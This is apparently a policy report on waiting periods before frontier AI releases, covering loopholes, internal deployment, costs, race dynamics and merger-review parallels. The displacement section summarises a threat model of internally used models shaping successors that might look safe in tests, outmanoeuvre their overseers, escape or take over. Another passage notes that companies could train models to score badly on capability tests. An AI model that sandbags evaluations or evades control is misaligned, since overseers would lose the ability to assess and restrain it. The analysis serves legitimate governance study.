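A government that wants the most from a 30-day testing window should let its allies start on the first day, because two teams are more likely to find a flaw if they test at the same time than if one waits for the other. Suppose that two independent teams each have a 5% chance per day of finding a particular flaw, and that the launch is 30 days away. If both test for the whole period, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. If the second team has to wait until the first has finished, they have only 30 days of testing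 between them, and the chance falls to 79%.

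## How developers could avoid a wait or move the risk elsewhere

The fourth premise of the argument for waiting is that the risk doesn't move elsewhere. A company could break the rule, for example by releasing a model on day 20 of a 30-day hold. It could avoid the rule lawfully, perhaps by calling the release something else. Or it could obey the rule while the risk appears somewhere the rule doesn't cover, which is called displacement.

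Developers would probably rarely break a rule on public release openly, because anyone can see that a model is on sale. Breaches of a rule about what happens inside a company are harder to detect. The AI Futures Project thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to enforce limits on how companies use their computing power if the penalties are harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

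### Lawful ways around a wait

Whether developers can lawfully avoid a waiting period depends on how a legislature defines a release, a model and its own jurisdiction. The table lists six ways they could do so and the kind of rule each one works against.

| Route | Release interval | Pre-release hold |
|---|---|---|
| Many small updates | Defeats it if updates don't count as releases | Defeats it if only new models have to wait |
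| A new name or a "preview" label | Defeats it if previews don't count | Defeats it if previews don't count |
| Registering an early checkpoint | No effect, because the clock starts at the last release | Defeats it if the released model may differ from the registered one |
| Staying just under a threshold | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| Launching first in another country | Defeats it if the rule covers only the home market | The same |
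| Publishing weights abroad | The same, and people at home can download them | The same |

A company could avoid a waiting period by spreading one large improvement over several updates, each too small to trigger the wait. Developers already change their models often after launch. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while changing the model behind it through ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced those changes, but none of the nine developers in the study gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one described in the safety report.

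Developers could easily avoid a waiting period if a legislature copied the EU guidelines' definition of a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer is part of the same model's life cycle, "never a new model". That does little harm in the AI Act, where a developer's duties continue after launch. But if only new models had to wait, a company could keep improving the same base model for years without waiting again. California's SB 53 also covers a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, according to Mayer Brown (2025), but Abraham and Bucknall note that laws rarely tie such phrases to a measurable change in behaviour.

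Abraham and Bucknall instead propose requiring a full re-evaluation when tests show a large enough shift in a model's benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability. A waiting period could use the same triggers, as long as regulators compared each update with the last model that had gone through a wait, so that small changes added up. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers may tune a model to the chosen tests while its behaviour changes in other ways. Secret or rotating tests would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

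A simpler way to avoid a wait is to label a release "experimental." Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from March 25, 2025, without publishing a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini said the company hadn't published one because it considered the release experimental, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a six-page report about three weeks after the launch. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking a voluntary commitment (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model.

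OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Willison notes that the public had already been able to use GPT-4.1 for two weeks under the code name Quasar. These cases show how much can depend on how a release is labelled, but they don't show how either company would behave under a legal wait, because neither was trying to escape one.

In their letter, the lawmakers ask Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. A law could use the same definition, whatever the company calls the release. The dispute would then be over who counts as the public, since a company could give a hundred thousand customers access and call it "limited". A very strict definition would stop the small public trials that can reveal faults developers have no test for.

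A company could also defeat a hold by registering an early checkpoint, training it for another 30 days and then releasing a version that nobody outside the company had tested. Testers already work on unfinished models for ordinary reasons. According to miclchen, METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint.

The hash that annawang proposes would expose a swap, but it covers only the weights. A developer could still change the model's behaviour by changing its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. A company could also register a new checkpoint every week. Each would wait the full 30 days, but testers would have four or five in the queue at any time and might properly examine only one. A regulator could limit how many checkpoints a company registers, but this would make it slower to submit a repaired model.

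If a waiting period applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a developer could stop a training run just below that threshold and make up the difference with better algorithms. The best parallel is from October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of computer chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections to other chips. The government took a year to tighten the rule enough to cover the A800.

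Thresholds for modified models could also let companies avoid a wait. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an outside company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, an outside company could add almost 10^25, about the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, without taking on those duties.

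Regulators could measure a model's ability instead of compute, but a company might then train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs that it lowered the scores deliberately. The auditors would need far more access than most outside testers have now.

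Companies can also launch where the rules are looser. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four American companies up to May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the same was true of 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Such delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

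That decline is encouraging for European customers, but it wouldn't make a national waiting period effective. If one country required a 90-day wait and its neighbours didn't, criminals abroad could use the model against the first country's hospitals while those hospitals were still waiting for access. Gun waiting periods have a similar problem near borders with states that don't have them. A country could apply its wait to its own developers' releases worldwide, but foreign developers would remain outside the rule and some domestic ones might move abroad.

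Publishing weights abroad is the hardest workaround to prevent. In the 1990s American law restricted exports of strong encryption software but not of printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them. Model weights could be sent abroad electronically, without printing anything. A law could treat publication anywhere as a release at home, and could make domestic companies responsible for foreign models they offer. The EU does something like this. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps its obligations when others build its model into European products, unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. But rules about products can't stop individuals from downloading the weights, or get them back afterwards.

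Most of these routes result from drafting flaws, and a careful legislature could close several of them. Displacement is more serious because it occurs even when the law is perfectly drafted and every company obeys it.

### The model that keeps working inside the company

*Beware delaying public deployment* sets out the displacement argument most fully. It is mainly about AI taking over, for its own ends or on behalf of a few people, and it describes a loop. A company uses a model internally to help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model, and the loop repeats.

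The catastrophe in this story happens after a public release, but the essay argues that a hold on public release would come too late, because the model used for the research would already have influenced its successor's goals. Stopping the release would also be very hard by then. The successor might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape, and thieves might copy it. Because it would be extremely useful, rivalry between companies or countries would also create strong pressure to release it.

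Meanwhile, legislators and the public would form their views of AI from models that were months out of date, and independent safety researchers would have to use weaker tools than the companies they were trying to check. Giving selected partners access would help a little, but the essay's author guesses that it would miss most of the benefits of a public release.

The argument is strongest if models do much of the work of building their successors. They clearly do some of it. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's production code in the second quarter of 2026. Writing code under human direction is still far from choosing a successor's goals, though models are getting closer to doing that.

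A company can keep using a model internally after releasing it to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by their use for privileged tasks, whether or not the public also has them. By that definition, a model that helps with research on its successor is as much a concern after its public launch as before. Releasing the model sooner makes the internal work safer only if outsiders notice something the company missed and can get the company to change course.

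The government's hold on Fable 5 in June 2026 may have shifted risk to a model the hold didn't cover. The export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors, and Anthropic finished training a successor in late June, according to reports cited by the America First Policy Institute. The Institute, which supports the Trump administration's AI policy, calls this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole". Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap, since its access period applies only to models that a company plans to release to partners. The Institute proposes requiring companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their best on the government's classified tests, whatever its stage of development. Disclosure would tell officials about the model but wouldn't by itself slow the company's use of it.

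A model can be stolen even before its developer uses it internally, and METR points out that switching the model off doesn't remove this risk. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a product to sell.

Models may also have weaker safeguards inside a company than outside it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out that safeguards often make a model less useful, and that companies experiment with versions trained never to refuse a request. Companies also have less commercial reason to fix faults that customers can't see. A model doing research might also have permission to change the code that trains or monitors its successor. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because companies publish little about internal use. Some companies have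 since tightened their controls. OpenAI, for example, required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

### A 90-day interval and a new model every 60 days

Even without a mandated waiting period, developers have models internally before the public does. The America First Policy Institute puts this gap at about two months in early 2026, partly because companies need weeks to prepare a model for customers. Stix and colleagues note that GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI before its release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, write that the gap is usually weeks or months.

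Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days and would release each one immediately if it could. That pace is realistic, since a reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post counted two months and 12 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Now suppose the law requires 90 days between public releases, counting from a release on day 0.

Over the next 360 days the company finishes six models but can release only four times. If it released them in order, the public would fall behind at a rate of

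1/60 − 1/90 = 1/180

of a model per day, or two models by the end of the year. But the company has no reason to release them in order. It would skip some and release the newest each time, which would close the gap on every release day.

The result changes if better models speed up the research. The last column of the table assumes that each model takes 10% less time to build than the one before, starting from 60 days. The figures show how many models behind the public is just before each release.

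| Just before the release on | Steady pace, released in order | Steady pace, newest released | Accelerating pace, newest released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 180 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Day 270 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Day 360 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If progress is steady, a sensible company would therefore never be more than one model ahead of the public. The gap keeps growing only if progress accelerates, which is the concern raised in *Beware delaying public deployment*.

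A 90-day pre-release hold would leave the public further behind than a 90-day interval between releases. Under the hold, every model would reach the public 90 days late, so at the steady pace the public would be one and a half models behind on average. Under the interval, the public would be half a model behind on average if the company released its newest model each time.

Counting models also understates the gap if each generation is a bigger improvement than the last. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts to estimate how much AI will speed up software research. In February 2029, the best model speeds it up 84-fold, while a model from three months earlier speeds it up ninefold. By May 2029, the figures are 1,700 and 84. The same three-month lag would leave outsiders about nine times slower in February and 20 times slower in May. These forecasts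 are very uncertain, and according to the post, they probably overstate the disadvantage for outsiders, many of whom work on problems where AI helps less than with software.

Companies may also keep their best models private. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected a public release. If the first group is right, a waiting period on public release would have little effect on the most important models, because companies would not release them publicly.

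### Replies to the displacement argument

The most direct reply is that a hold keeps a dangerous model away from outsiders who would misuse it. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many such harms, including cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this benefit in the near term, but considers the effect of delay unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful after that, because society would be less prepared when powerful models arrived. It also describes the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low. The near-term benefit could easily be decisive for someone mainly worried about a biological attack next year.

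A hold can also slow rivals, who could otherwise use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. According to the essay, helping rivals in these ways is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model.

Defenders may gain time as well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender who both rely on AI. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. If each step has a chance *κ* of succeeding in a given week, each takes 1/*κ* weeks on average.

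With their estimates for Claude Mythos, the attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

and the defender about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, the attack takes about 12 weeks, so the defender usually finishes first. Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker keeps its lead.

In the main version of Landolt and colleagues' model, the best head start for defenders is 168 days, much longer than the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. The 168-day figure isn't reliable enough to put in a law. It falls to 84 days with one flaw to race over instead of two. The success rates come from GPT-5.1 playing five security experts, and the team chose a cost of delay from the range in which an intermediate head start is best.

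As with Project Glasswing, the benefit in the analysis comes from giving defenders the AI first, which a waiting period alone doesn't require. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

The most direct way to address displacement is to place the hold before internal use, as annawang's proposal and the nine-month lag on AI research both do. *Beware delaying public deployment* partly supports this approach, suggesting in a footnote that companies should publicly release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research. It also describes its case against public holds as tentative. Its author is "far from confident" that such policies do net harm, partly because delaying public release might make it politically easier to slow internal work later.

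A hold on internal use has weaknesses too. Staff would still have to use the model to test it, and a company could present useful research as testing. But without an exception for testing, the company would learn less during the wait. Thieves could still steal the weights. If the public got the model before the company's own researchers did, outsiders could misuse it sooner, so safeguards against misuse would have to be ready earlier.

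Regulators would also need to know how companies use their models internally. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). If a company produced a new model every 60 days, a quarterly summary could arrive after the company had already started using the next model.

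## What waiting costs, and how it changes competition

A mandatory wait would delay the benefits of each new release, but people could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they would miss only the new model's improvements over it.

### Who pays

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. In early 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the frontier advances by about 2 points a month, a 30-day hold keeps the public about 2 points behind, a quarter of that difference, and a 90-day hold keeps it about 6 points behind, three quarters of the difference.

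A quarter of a step hardly matters for most office work, but it could matter a lot in medicine. If a model leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, and a 30-day hold delays the treatment by 30 days, about 82 people die who would have lived. Nobody can identify them, just as nobody can identify most of the patients who die while a useful drug is under review. Early access for medical researchers would avoid much of this loss.

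A waiting period can also hurt people who defend computer systems, because attackers don't have to wait. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the updates. A waiting period for American models would leave GLM 5.3 available, but it could keep a better model from the people writing the patches, unless they got early access as they did with Claude Mythos.

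Developers lose sales while they wait to release a model. If a company has $60 billion in annual revenue, about $164 million a day, and each new model raises its sales by 5%, holding one model for 30 days costs it about $250 million, and holding it for 90 days costs about $740 million. With six models a year, the 30-day rule costs the company 2.5% of its revenue. Society as a whole loses less than the company does, because some of those sales would have come from rivals' customers.

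Waiting is hardest on smaller firms, because a large developer can keep selling its previous model while a start-up that has just finished its first has nothing to sell. If the start-up spends $20 million a month, a 90-day hold means raising another $60 million before it earns anything. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt it, but a threshold based only on training compute might not. Uncertainty about the rules makes waiting harder still. In September, Stan reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its review framework.

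Suppose a 30-day hold causes losses totaling $1 billion per model. If it improves one release decision in twenty, each improved decision has to prevent more than $20 billion of harm on average for the hold to be worth its cost. A chatbot that flatters its users probably does less harm than that in a month.

### Why each developer releases early

The costs look different if developers would rather wait but are afraid to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes them as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

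Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model. If they launch on the same day, each earns 10. If one launches first, it takes 4 from the other. A developer that skips its last tests to launch early also loses 3, on average, to accidents, repairs and damaged trust. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B tests for longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for longer** | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
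| **A releases early** | 11, 6 | 7, 7 |

If A expects B to keep testing, A earns 11 by releasing early and 10 by testing. If A expects B to release early, A earns 7 by also releasing early and 6 by testing. So A releases early whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both release early and earn 7 each, though they would each earn 10 if both kept testing.

A wait that binds both developers leaves only the outcome in the top left cell, which raises each developer's payoff by 3. If the wait binds only A, B still releases early. A's payoff then falls from 7 to 6, and B's rises from 7 to 11. The public still gets one undertested model, and the company that released it now leads the market.

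The result depends on the value of being first. If an early launch took only 2 from the rival, releasing early while B tested would earn A 9 instead of 10. Testing would then be the better choice whatever B did, and the developers wouldn't need a rule to make them wait. They might still need one because the table leaves out harm to everyone else.

It also treats the launch as a single event, when these companies release models every few weeks. Suppose that each developer tests for longer until the other breaks the pattern, and releases early ever after. Let δ be how much a developer values the next round compared with this one. Breaking the pattern gains 1 now but costs 3 in every later round, so a developer does better by keeping to it if

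3 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which holds whenever δ is at least 1/4. Two patient developers should therefore be able to manage without a law.

Real developers have a harder time because there are more than two of them and none can easily see how long another has tested a model. An explicit agreement may also raise antitrust problems, according to a comment by Geoff Penington of OpenAI quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws nevertheless urged the companies to work together on pacing. A legally required wait would give developers a common minimum without any private agreement, which is probably its main advantage over voluntary restraint.

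### What the race turns into

If every company must wait the same length of time after registering a model, they race to register first, so the payoff table applies to the work they do before registering. A company might rush its safety training to start the waiting period sooner, and count on that period to reveal anything it missed.

Under the yearly schedule in *Rolling thresholds*, a company that misses the June 30 deadline has to wait another year, so companies would be under intense pressure in the last weeks of June. American drug regulators approved many drugs just before their own deadlines, and AI developers would have at least as strong a reason to submit models that weren't quite ready.

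Release intervals can also make releases fewer and larger. If a company finishes a model every 60 days and the frontier advances by 2 index points a month, each release is a jump of 4 points. With a 90-day interval, the average jump is 6 points. The public gains 24 points a year either way, but in four steps instead of six. Whether this does any harm depends on how the difficulty of adapting grows with the size of the jump. If it grows with the square of the jump, the yearly total rises from 6 × 4² = 96 to 4 × 6² = 144, a 50% increase. If it grows in proportion to the jump, the total stays the same, and testers benefit from having fewer models to examine. A pre-release hold avoids the problem because companies can release the same number of models, only later.

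Rules that restrict research may lead to a bigger jump in AI capabilities when they end than rules that only delay release. The AI Futures Project warns that under a long international agreement, a lot of computing power could go unused for improving AI, and that developers might use it to advance very fast if the agreement collapsed. A hold on public release carries much less of this risk because the company can keep training and running models during the hold.

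### The lead over foreign and open models

An American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so the cases where one developer waits and the other doesn't (the bottom-left and top-right cells of the payoff table) matter more between countries than within one. The disadvantage of waiting depends on how far behind the foreign developers are, and estimates of that gap range from about two months to more than eight.

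Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model had reached its score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. A single reading can mislead because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

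Other measures put the gap higher. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, though on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

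The table shows each estimate minus the length of a hold on American releases. A month is counted as 30 days, and the foreign developer is assumed to continue at the same speed.

| Comparison | Source | Lead now | After a 30-day hold | After a 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | Raschka | 64 days | 34 days | 26 days behind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days | 63 days | 3 days |
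| Open and closed models, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |

A 30-day hold leaves a lead on every measure, but a 90-day hold uses up most of the smaller leads. The first row corresponds to Kimi K3.1 Pro matching Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 90 days, it would have come out on November 30, almost four weeks after anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an equally capable Chinese model.

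However, the hold would shrink the public lead only once. If every American release comes out 90 days late, the lead falls by up to 90 days and then stays there, while the models inside American companies can keep improving at full speed. A wait before research use would reduce the lead more because it slows the improvement itself. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, which is as long as the gap Epoch AI reports between open and closed models.

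An overall lead is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, British and American government testers gave the model 41 tasks that involved attacking software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks. A hold on American models can keep an ability from criminals only until someone publishes an open model that has it, so the lead also limits how long a hold can help prevent misuse.

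A counterargument is that Chinese developers are partly following American ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that found increasingly sophisticated methods for training domestic models on the output of American ones. Slower American releases would leave those developers less to copy.

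If a fraction *f* of a rival's progress depends on copying public American models, a hold of *T* days reduces the lead by roughly

(1 − *f*) × *T*.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If China took twelve months to close a six-month lead, the midpoint of that range, it would be advancing at half speed, so *f* would be about a half and a 90-day hold would shorten the lead by about 45 days. This is a crude use of an uncertain estimate, but 45 days is probably a better guess than zero or 90.

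Recent events don't settle how large *f* is. American companies and agencies tightened their defences against copying in the late summer of 2026, and Chinese labs then went more than two months without a notable flagship, which some observers took as proof that they couldn't advance on their own. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, points to Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample because it arrived in October despite those defences. But a two-month gap is weak evidence in any industry, and Moonshot could have collected its training data before the defences were tightened.

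The AI Futures Project gives two more replies to the fear of losing to China. The United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign intelligence services, so a model built in a hurry may end up in China soon after it is finished. Both replies are reasonable, but the first requires officials to notice in time that the lead is shrinking, and the measures of the lead given above differ by several months.

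### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, they say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. Willison (2026) later put the number of signatures at 1,324.

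The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't mention a waiting period. Mowshowitz thinks so many people could sign because they had to agree only that the option should exist. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, objected that the letter plays down the chance that AI destroys civilisation.

The letter is useful testimony for the race argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and people inside a company are well placed to know whether competition makes them move faster than they would like. But by one count on the day of publication, only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The leading companies also have the most to gain from a rule that keeps others from overtaking them.

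The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the letter's three main claims. It found empirical support for the first, that companies are close to automating AI research, but how much this would speed up progress was less clear. Anthropic's benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August. The other two claims were that automated research would be dangerous and that having the option to pace it is a good response. These were harder to measure, but the Institute couldn't rule them out.

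It also called "pacing" vague and proposed a more specific version. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and treat these as thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, society's defences, or getting existing models into wider use. This is closer to an approval gate than a waiting period, because it takes effect only when a company crosses a threshold.

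Two of the Institute's five criteria for good policy are directly relevant to waiting periods. A rule should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and it shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries. A hold on public release does badly on the first criterion. The nine-month limit on research use does much better, because customers get each model as soon as it is ready. Either rule does badly on the second if it applies only to American companies.

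The usual answer is an international agreement, but each government would need to know that the other was keeping to it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the same think tank, recommends developing ways to check how another country uses its AI chips without exposing its secrets. They write that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on this. They also recommend tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which would give the United States more time for caution. China might see those controls as a reason not to cooperate, so the two recommendations may conflict.

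### When economic models favour delay

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. The economy can adopt the technology sector by sector, but some sectors may be unable to stop using it afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage.

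The result depends on the assumption that society learns about the risk as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Joshua Gans changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people learn about harms mainly by using AI, delaying its use also delays the evidence. Gans finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

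A small example combines the two results. Suppose a technology gives a benefit of 10 a year for two years, but has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, each year of use also does 40 of damage. A year of use without further evidence is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. If society learns the truth after the first year and can still stop, the second year is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table shows the expected total for each choice.

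| How society learns | Adopt now, can stop later | Adopt now, can't stop | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence arrives either way | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| The evidence comes only from use | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Waiting is better than adopting only when people can gather the evidence without using the technology and can't undo its adoption. Published weights meet both conditions if testers can find the danger before release. A model that the company can still withdraw is closer to the first column, where adoption can be undone. When only public use reveals a fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery, the lower row applies and waiting gives the worst result.

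But being able to stop later doesn't always justify adopting now, because the first year's damage remains. For example, withdrawing a model that helped someone start an epidemic wouldn't end the epidemic. If the damage were 60 instead of 40, a year of use without evidence would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2. Adopting now and stopping later would then be worth 6, less than the 8 from waiting for evidence that would arrive anyway. Waiting is better whenever the damage exceeds 50, because the first year's expected harm is then greater than its benefit.

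## Which features of a rule decide whether waiting helps

Two laws could both make companies wait 30 days and have very different effects. One might give government testers full access to the model and the power to stop its release, while the other might let the 30 days pass without anyone testing or changing the model. American merger review shows how much these details matter, because it combines a wait with a review and the government publishes the results every year.

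### The wait before a merger

Before 1976, rival companies sometimes merged quietly and hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the government noticed. The economist Thomas Wollmann describes these "midnight mergers" in *How to Get Away with Merger*. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies report most large deals in advance and wait before completing them.

The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* sets out the procedure for merger review. Both companies file information about the deal with the two agencies, and typically can't complete it for 30 days. If the agencies see no problem, they can end the wait early or let it run out. If either agency has doubts, it can demand more documents and data through a Second Request. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they have substantially complied.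 If the agency still does nothing, they may merge. The agency has to go to court to stop a merger that the companies won't abandon.

When the waiting period expires, the act therefore goes ahead by default, as it would under a pre-release hold. But the agency can postpone the expiry for a long time by asking questions. The law firm Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that Second Request investigations averaged 9.1 months in the first half of 2026 and over a year for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's top public model for only 75 days, so a nine-month review would last about as long as three or four such models held that position in succession.

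### How often the review changes the outcome

In the year to September 2025, companies reported 1,944 deals that the agencies could have investigated in depth. The agencies sent Second Requests in 41 cases, about 2%. They took enforcement action against 18 deals, including 16 reported under the Act, or roughly one reported deal in 120. Of the 18, companies restructured four and abandoned another four without a lawsuit. The other ten led to settlements or went to court.

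Deals seem much more likely to be changed or abandoned once a reviewer has a specific doubt. Akin found public outcomes for 16 Second Request investigations that ended in the first half of 2026. Seven ended in settlements, the companies abandoned two deals, and the other seven deals went through without a settlement. The count leaves out undisclosed investigations, so the true share of deals changed or abandoned may be lower than 9 in 16. Still, the 30-day wait seems useful mainly because it lets the agencies pick out the few deals that need a longer look.

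These counts leave out mergers that companies never attempt because they expect a challenge. In 2000, Congress amended the Act to raise the reporting threshold for deals from $15 million to $50 million, starting in February 2001. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply.

Wollmann later studied about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics. Companies had to report roughly half of them. Other things being equal, an exemption from reporting made enforcement about 90% less likely. When exempt deals greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%. Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost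 the government $10 million. He leaves out the companies' costs, but they would have to be enormous to outweigh the benefits.

This is good evidence for a package of notice, time and legal power, but not for the wait alone. Wollmann himself thinks enforcement is limited by a lack of timely information. A later policy change provides a rough test of extra waiting without extra work. In February 2021 the agencies stopped ending waits early, and they started again four years later, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). In between, nearly every harmless deal had to wait the full period. The agencies investigated 3.0% of deals in depth in fiscal 2020, 1.6% in 2022, 2.1% in 2023 and 3.0% in 2024. Other things changed in those years, but nothing suggests that the longer wait for harmless deals helped the agencies find more bad ones.

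### Deals just below the threshold

Companies also adjust their deals to escape the review. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found an abnormal number of American mergers from 2001 to 2019 priced just below the reporting threshold (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The cluster moved with the threshold each year and didn't appear among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt whatever their size. Buyers kept the price down partly by offering the seller's managers jobs, or payments that depended on later results.

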